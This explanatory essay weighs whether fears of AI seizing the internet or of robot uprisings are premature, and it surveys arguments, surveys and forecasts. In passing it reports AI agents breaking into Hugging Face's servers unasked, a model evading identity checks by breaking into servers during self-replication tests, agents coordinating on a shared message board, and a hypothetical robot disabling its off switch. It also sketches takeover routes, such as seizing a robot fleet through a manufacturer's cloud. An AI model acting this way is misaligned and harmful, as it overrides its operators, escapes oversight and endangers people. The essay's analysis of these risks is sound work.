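Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts landmines and blinding lasers. The talks require consensus, so one country can block an agreement. A group of experts had until 2026 to draft the elements of a possible new agreement and was due to submit its work to a conference of the treaty's members from 16 to 20 November.

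Most governments want limits. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6 for a resolution urging the group to finish its work and open the way to negotiations. The United States and Russia, two of the countries whose weapons a treaty would most need to cover, voted against it.

Even a complete treaty text in November would not have restrained anyone by the end of the year, because a new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after the twentieth country accepts it. It also binds only the countries that accept it. Existing laws of war, including the ban on attacking civilians, apply to autonomous weapons, but drone pilots in Kherson have broken that ban while in full control of their drones.

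### Why this is not an uprising

The drones in Ukraine meet more of the conditions for a robot uprising than any humanoid robot does. There are millions of them, and they can reach and kill people. But they attack on an army's orders, whereas machines rebelling against people in general would attack both sides.

The hijacked robots also had no aim of their own, since researchers chose whom they hit. The cars in Wuhan acted simultaneously without an order, but they had no target. An uprising would require machines with motives of their own, and these cases don't show any.

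That motive could come from outside the robots. An AI agent that broke into a manufacturer's cloud service could give orders to the whole fleet, and the robots would follow them without any motive of their own, as a hijacked router does. People carried out all the hijackings described here. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into a company's servers without anyone asking them to, and a robot company's servers are not obviously harder to break into.

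An AI that hijacked FPV drones would soon run out of them, because it would need soldiers to arm the next batch. Robotaxis would be more useful to it because they need no ammunition, and at any hour many of them are already charged and driving among people.

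## Whether "not yet" means "no need to worry"

Machines can already do a lot of damage when people direct them, but nothing suggests that an AI system could yet seize the internet or that robots could sustain an uprising. A danger that is impossible today may still arrive before anyone is ready for it, so the many people who conclude that the fear is premature need a further premise. They might say that the danger is too remote for anyone to do useful work on it now, that worrying about it draws attention from nearer harms, or that nobody need act until those who warn of it have proved their case.

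### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known argument that the threat is too remote to work on in 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might face that problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

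Ng thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His evidence was that translation programs had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. Translation programs have since become much better, largely through bigger neural networks trained on even more text, so the example is now evidence against his view. He was right that people learn a language from far less text than machines need, but this has limited machines less than he expected.

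Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He objected that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

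His more important point is that when to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes, as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a defence. If the danger is W years away and people need P years to prepare, they can afford to wait W − P years before starting. If P is longer than W, they are already late.

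Ng's comparison covers only W, but Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the machine-intelligence company Numenta, also addressed P. *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015) quotes him as saying that there would be no existential threat in the coming decades and that "we can easily change direction" if one appeared. He thus thought P was short, but he gave no reason.

### How long preparation takes

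The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for connected products, shows how long P can be. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, and its main requirements are due to apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to supply security updates, in most cases for at least five years. The law will do little for the TV boxes and routers people already own. If households replace these devices about every five years, most of those in use will be covered by the end of 2032, about ten years after the proposal.

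If a government without such a law started today and took equally long, it would finish in early 2037. That would be about seven years too late if AI botnets became a serious danger in 2030. If they became one in 2045, the government could wait until 2034 to start. Amodei's period ends in September 2027, before the main duties apply even in Europe, so anyone who takes his date seriously has to rely on faster measures, such as internet providers quarantining infected customers.

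The comparison favours sceptics more for a robot uprising. Even if shipments tripled every year, there would not be enough humanoids to police the world until about the end of 2032, whereas Unitree fixed some of its robots' flaws within months. Flaws that need new hardware take longer to fix, so makers should fix those before they sell millions of robots.

Ng might reply that astronomers would know the asteroid's path, but nobody in 2015 knew what dangerous AI would look like. Early work could easily have gone into controlling machines that nobody built. Russell himself proposed, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, machines that start out uncertain about what people value and learn it by watching them. Today's leading language models do not follow that design.

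But some early work proved useful. In 2017, two years after Ng's interview, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. They meant it partly as safety research, and a version of it became a standard step in making chatbots. It also made chatbots easier to sell, which may have sped up the race that Christiano now fears.

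### Forecasts that missed

Russell also distrusts confident statements that something is far off. He recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. A working reactor took another nine years. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens, because people remember spectacular mistakes and forget dull forecasts that came true.

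AI has had similar surprises. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players 19 years later. Robotics may be having such a surprise now, if Jie Tan's revised estimate for home robots is right.

Warnings about AI have been wrong too. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far more intelligent than any person would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century, and that people would need to keep it under control. In November 2014, a few months before Ng's interview, Elon Musk wrote that something seriously dangerous might happen within five years, "10 years at most", a period that ended in 2024. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it that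 November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

Russell himself wrote in 2016 that there were "probably decades" to plan for superintelligent machines. He may be right, but fewer of his colleagues would agree now. Neither side has predicted well enough for anyone to plan around a single date. Since W could be much shorter or longer than anyone's best guess, it makes sense to start early on the preparations that take a long time and leave the quick ones until the danger is clearer.

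### Who has to prove what

Greg Notch's complaint about missing predicates was a fair request for Amodei's reasoning. To say that people can ignore a danger until someone proves it would be a much stronger claim. Russell instead demands proof from the sceptics, who he wrote "have failed to explain why superintelligent AI systems will necessarily remain under human control". But nobody could prove that about any technology, and the argument will never end if each side may demand certainty from the other.

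In other fields, the burden of proof depends on how much harm a mistake would do and who would suffer it. A prosecutor has to prove guilt because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe because patients would suffer if it were not. By that standard, someone who wants to halt AI development should have to make a much stronger case than someone who wants companies to keep records of what their agents do. A company that gives agents access to the internet should also have to provide some evidence that it can stop them.

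A simple sum shows how an unlikely event can deserve some effort:

expected loss = probability × cost

Suppose an AI botnet would cause $200 billion of damage, the low end of Amodei's range, and a prevention programme would cut the probability of such a botnet by a quarter. The programme is then worth up to a quarter of the expected loss.

| Probability of the botnet | Expected loss | Most the programme is worth |
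|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $20 million | $5 million |
| 0.1% | $200 million | $50 million |
| 1% | $2 billion | $500 million |
| 10% | $20 billion | $5 billion |

If the chance of the botnet is 1%, it would probably never happen, but spending $400 million on the programme would still be worthwhile. However, the answer varies a thousandfold across the table, and nobody can show which row is right. This calculation is also easy to abuse, because anyone can imagine a catastrophe so costly that even a one-in-a-million chance of it seems to justify an enormous budget.

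Careful forecasters' probabilities have the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills roughly 800 million people by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. Multiplying those probabilities by the death toll gives an expected loss of 80,000 to 2.8 million lives. Even the lower figure is about as many people as die on American roads in two years. But no such catastrophe has happened, so the forecasters can't check their percentages against past cases.

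One way to rely less on the sum is to favour measures that would be worthwhile even if no AI botnet ever appeared. Replacing neglected routers, for example, would still reduce ordinary crime, but a plan to shut down large parts of the internet makes sense only if such a botnet does appear.

### Whether distant fears crowd out nearer harms

CBS News wrote that fears of AI seizing the internet or wiping out humanity "obscure more immediate threats posed by AI". Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported Ng's view that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of people losing their jobs. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Sherman in 2015 that people should worry about trading programs crashing the economy and power grids overreacting, not about computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us".

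Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In three survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI causing a catastrophe and others headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

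That does not settle the matter for governments or research groups, which have limited staff and money. A team that spends a year studying AI takeover cannot spend the same year on job losses. Experts, at least, seem able to consider both kinds of risk. When Saeri and colleagues asked 272 of them to pick their three greatest concerns for the next five years, the most common choices included cyberattacks and weapons (27%), concentration of power (24%) and disinformation (22%).

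The nearer and more distant dangers also overlap. CBS News cited the attack on Hugging Face as an immediate threat that the larger fear obscures, but Amodei based his larger fear on the same attack. Better monitoring of agents would help with both kinds of danger. The distraction argument is stronger against worrying about a robot uprising, since special guns for fighting robots would do nothing about lost jobs or faulty robotaxis.

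### Harm without robots

Robots' clumsy hands and small batteries are reassuring only if an AI would need a body to do harm. In the 2016 article, Russell called the idea of armies of killer robots "just silly", but he thought a machine that was very good at pursuing the wrong objective could be a serious danger. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said AI would be able to "cause complete chaos just by talking to people", design biological viruses and carry out devastating cyberattacks, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher in AI safety and security, told CBS News that swarms could steal money, disrupt hospitals and manipulate financial markets.

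Criminals have already shown that some of this is possible. In February 2016 hackers sent false payment orders for nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank. They got away with $81 million through accounts that accomplices had opened in the Philippines. Bank staff stopped another $20 million after somebody noticed that the order misspelled "foundation". The hackers worked remotely, but they still needed people to collect the money.

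Fraudsters regularly recruit strangers online to move stolen money, and many recruits never learn whom they are working for. An AI could hire people in the same way. But hired people can refuse, steal from their employer, talk to the police or do the job badly. The more people a plan needs, the more chances there are for one of them to expose it.

Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND made a much broader claim to CBS News. He said of AI getting its way, "we don't know how, but we know it's going to". Notch objected to this kind of claim because it leaves out every step. Russell's comparison with AlphaGo is a partial defence, since a beginner can be sure of losing to AlphaGo without being able to predict its moves. However, players in an ordinary game of Go start out nearly equal. An AI would start without money, legal rights or computer chips of its own, and even a brilliant player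 can lose after giving the opponent a big enough head start.

Sceptics reply that people control those resources. John Thickstun, for example, argues that agents would need human help to get many more chips. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research told Sherman that people would be "very proactive" about how they put AI systems to use. OpenAI's failure to act on its warnings in May and June 2026 is evidence against his claim, at least for one company. Deborah Johnson, who taught ethics at the University of Virginia, pointed out that people decide which tasks to delegate to machines and whether the machines are reliable enough. But people may delegate too much. David Krueger, who runs the AI risk nonprofit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people increasingly hand over life-or-death decisions, including whom to kill in a war.

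An AI without robots could do great harm, especially if it had human accomplices. But it would have much more trouble surviving afterwards if people stopped maintaining its machines.

### Would an AI need people?

An AI runs on chips that people make, in buildings they maintain, with electricity from power stations they operate. If it killed those people, it would soon stop working. A sensible AI would therefore have a strong reason to keep them alive, even if it cared nothing about them.

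The argument fits Russell's own reasoning. He wrote that a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee would have an incentive to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee once someone has switched it off. A permanent blackout would also stop the robot, so if machines would protect themselves for the sake of their goals, they should protect the electricity supply too.

An AI would need people for some things much sooner than for others. Without staff or fuel deliveries, much of the electricity grid would probably fail within days. Chips wear out more slowly. If a tenth of an AI's remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would still have about half of them after six and a half years. So an AI that found a way to keep the power on could do without chip factories for several years.

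An AI's dependence on people restrains it only if it plans ahead. The Slammer worm, for example, could not have chosen to spare a power station in order to keep itself running. More capable agents may not look far ahead either. An agent whose task ends in an hour loses nothing if the electricity fails next week, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack knowingly risked their own runs. Such an agent could cause the industrial accident that Moshe Vardi fears. Dependence on people is therefore the best protection against a patient, calculating enemy like Skynet, but weak protection against an agent that breaks something it does not understand.

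An AI could also depend on people and still control them. Dictators have always needed the farmers, soldiers and engineers they ruled. People would want to keep the power stations running anyway, because they need electricity too. An AI might only have to pay them, deceive them or make a strike too dangerous. Needing human workers would make it irrational for an AI to exterminate people, but would do much less to stop it from dominating them.

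That need gives people some power while it lasts. Saeri and colleagues discuss an analysis in which ordinary people have influence partly because economies and states need their labour and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and citizens can vote. If AI took over more of the work, those checks could weaken without any attack or any single moment when people lost control.

A robot workforce could eventually end AI's dependence on people, but it would have to repair itself, keep power stations running and make advanced chips without human help. Today's humanoids cannot even repair each other, so the dependence argument is very likely to hold through 2029. Beyond that, Russell's comparison of durations applies to this argument too, because people would need to decide how much of this work to hand over before robots could do all of it.

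### What experts estimate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it would be impossible or require extreme sacrifices. For this to happen, AI would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Experts disagreed about how likely this was, and some thought it implausible.

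The review concluded that present systems did not pose an immediate risk of this kind. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting computers. But the review also said that, although the likelihood and timing of the danger were unclear, preparation might have to start well in advance, which is close to Russell's view.

Events since the review came out in February 2026 have made some of its findings less reassuring. The review described the evidence that agents might collude as limited, but five months later about 1,200 agents shared a message board at OpenAI. The self-replication tests in May also showed a model avoiding identity checks by breaking into servers. Neither case was a loss of control as the review defines it, because Hugging Face shut the agents out within days and the researchers had set up the test servers themselves.

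Surveys of AI researchers show growing concern. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported on the latest survey by the research group AI Impacts, which collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The question had no deadline, so the 10% is not an estimate of near-term risk.

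Researchers also expected powerful AI sooner. In the 2016 survey, they put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, and in the latest survey, by 2042. But when respondents to the latest survey were asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, they answered 2098, though the two questions seem to describe nearly the same achievement. The 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

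Only about 10% of those invited replied, and the survey probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of its questions took the perspective of people who already expected disaster. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London reached a more reassuring conclusion from its own survey of over 4,000 researchers.

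Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending an event on the subject at Harvard, using a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their median answer was about 50%, ten times the figure researchers gave in 2023.

Estimates with a deadline vary even more, partly because they measure different events.

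| Who | Event | Deadline | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel (Saeri and colleagues) | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasting tournaments | AI catastrophe with about 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction from AI | Within a decade, from 2026 | Over 10% |

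Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Christiano spoke in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but gave no percentage.

The expert panel's estimate comes closest to Amodei's warning, because a botnet that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would meet the panel's definition of a catastrophe. But the 21.5% also covers many other events, including deliberate attacks by people using AI, so it is not the chance of a botnet acting on its own. The panel's percentages may also be too high. It gave all 24 of the risks it considered, including false information and environmental harm, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by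 2030, even if governments and companies took sensible precautions. With those precautions, its estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold that view while thinking a catastrophe unlikely, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down.
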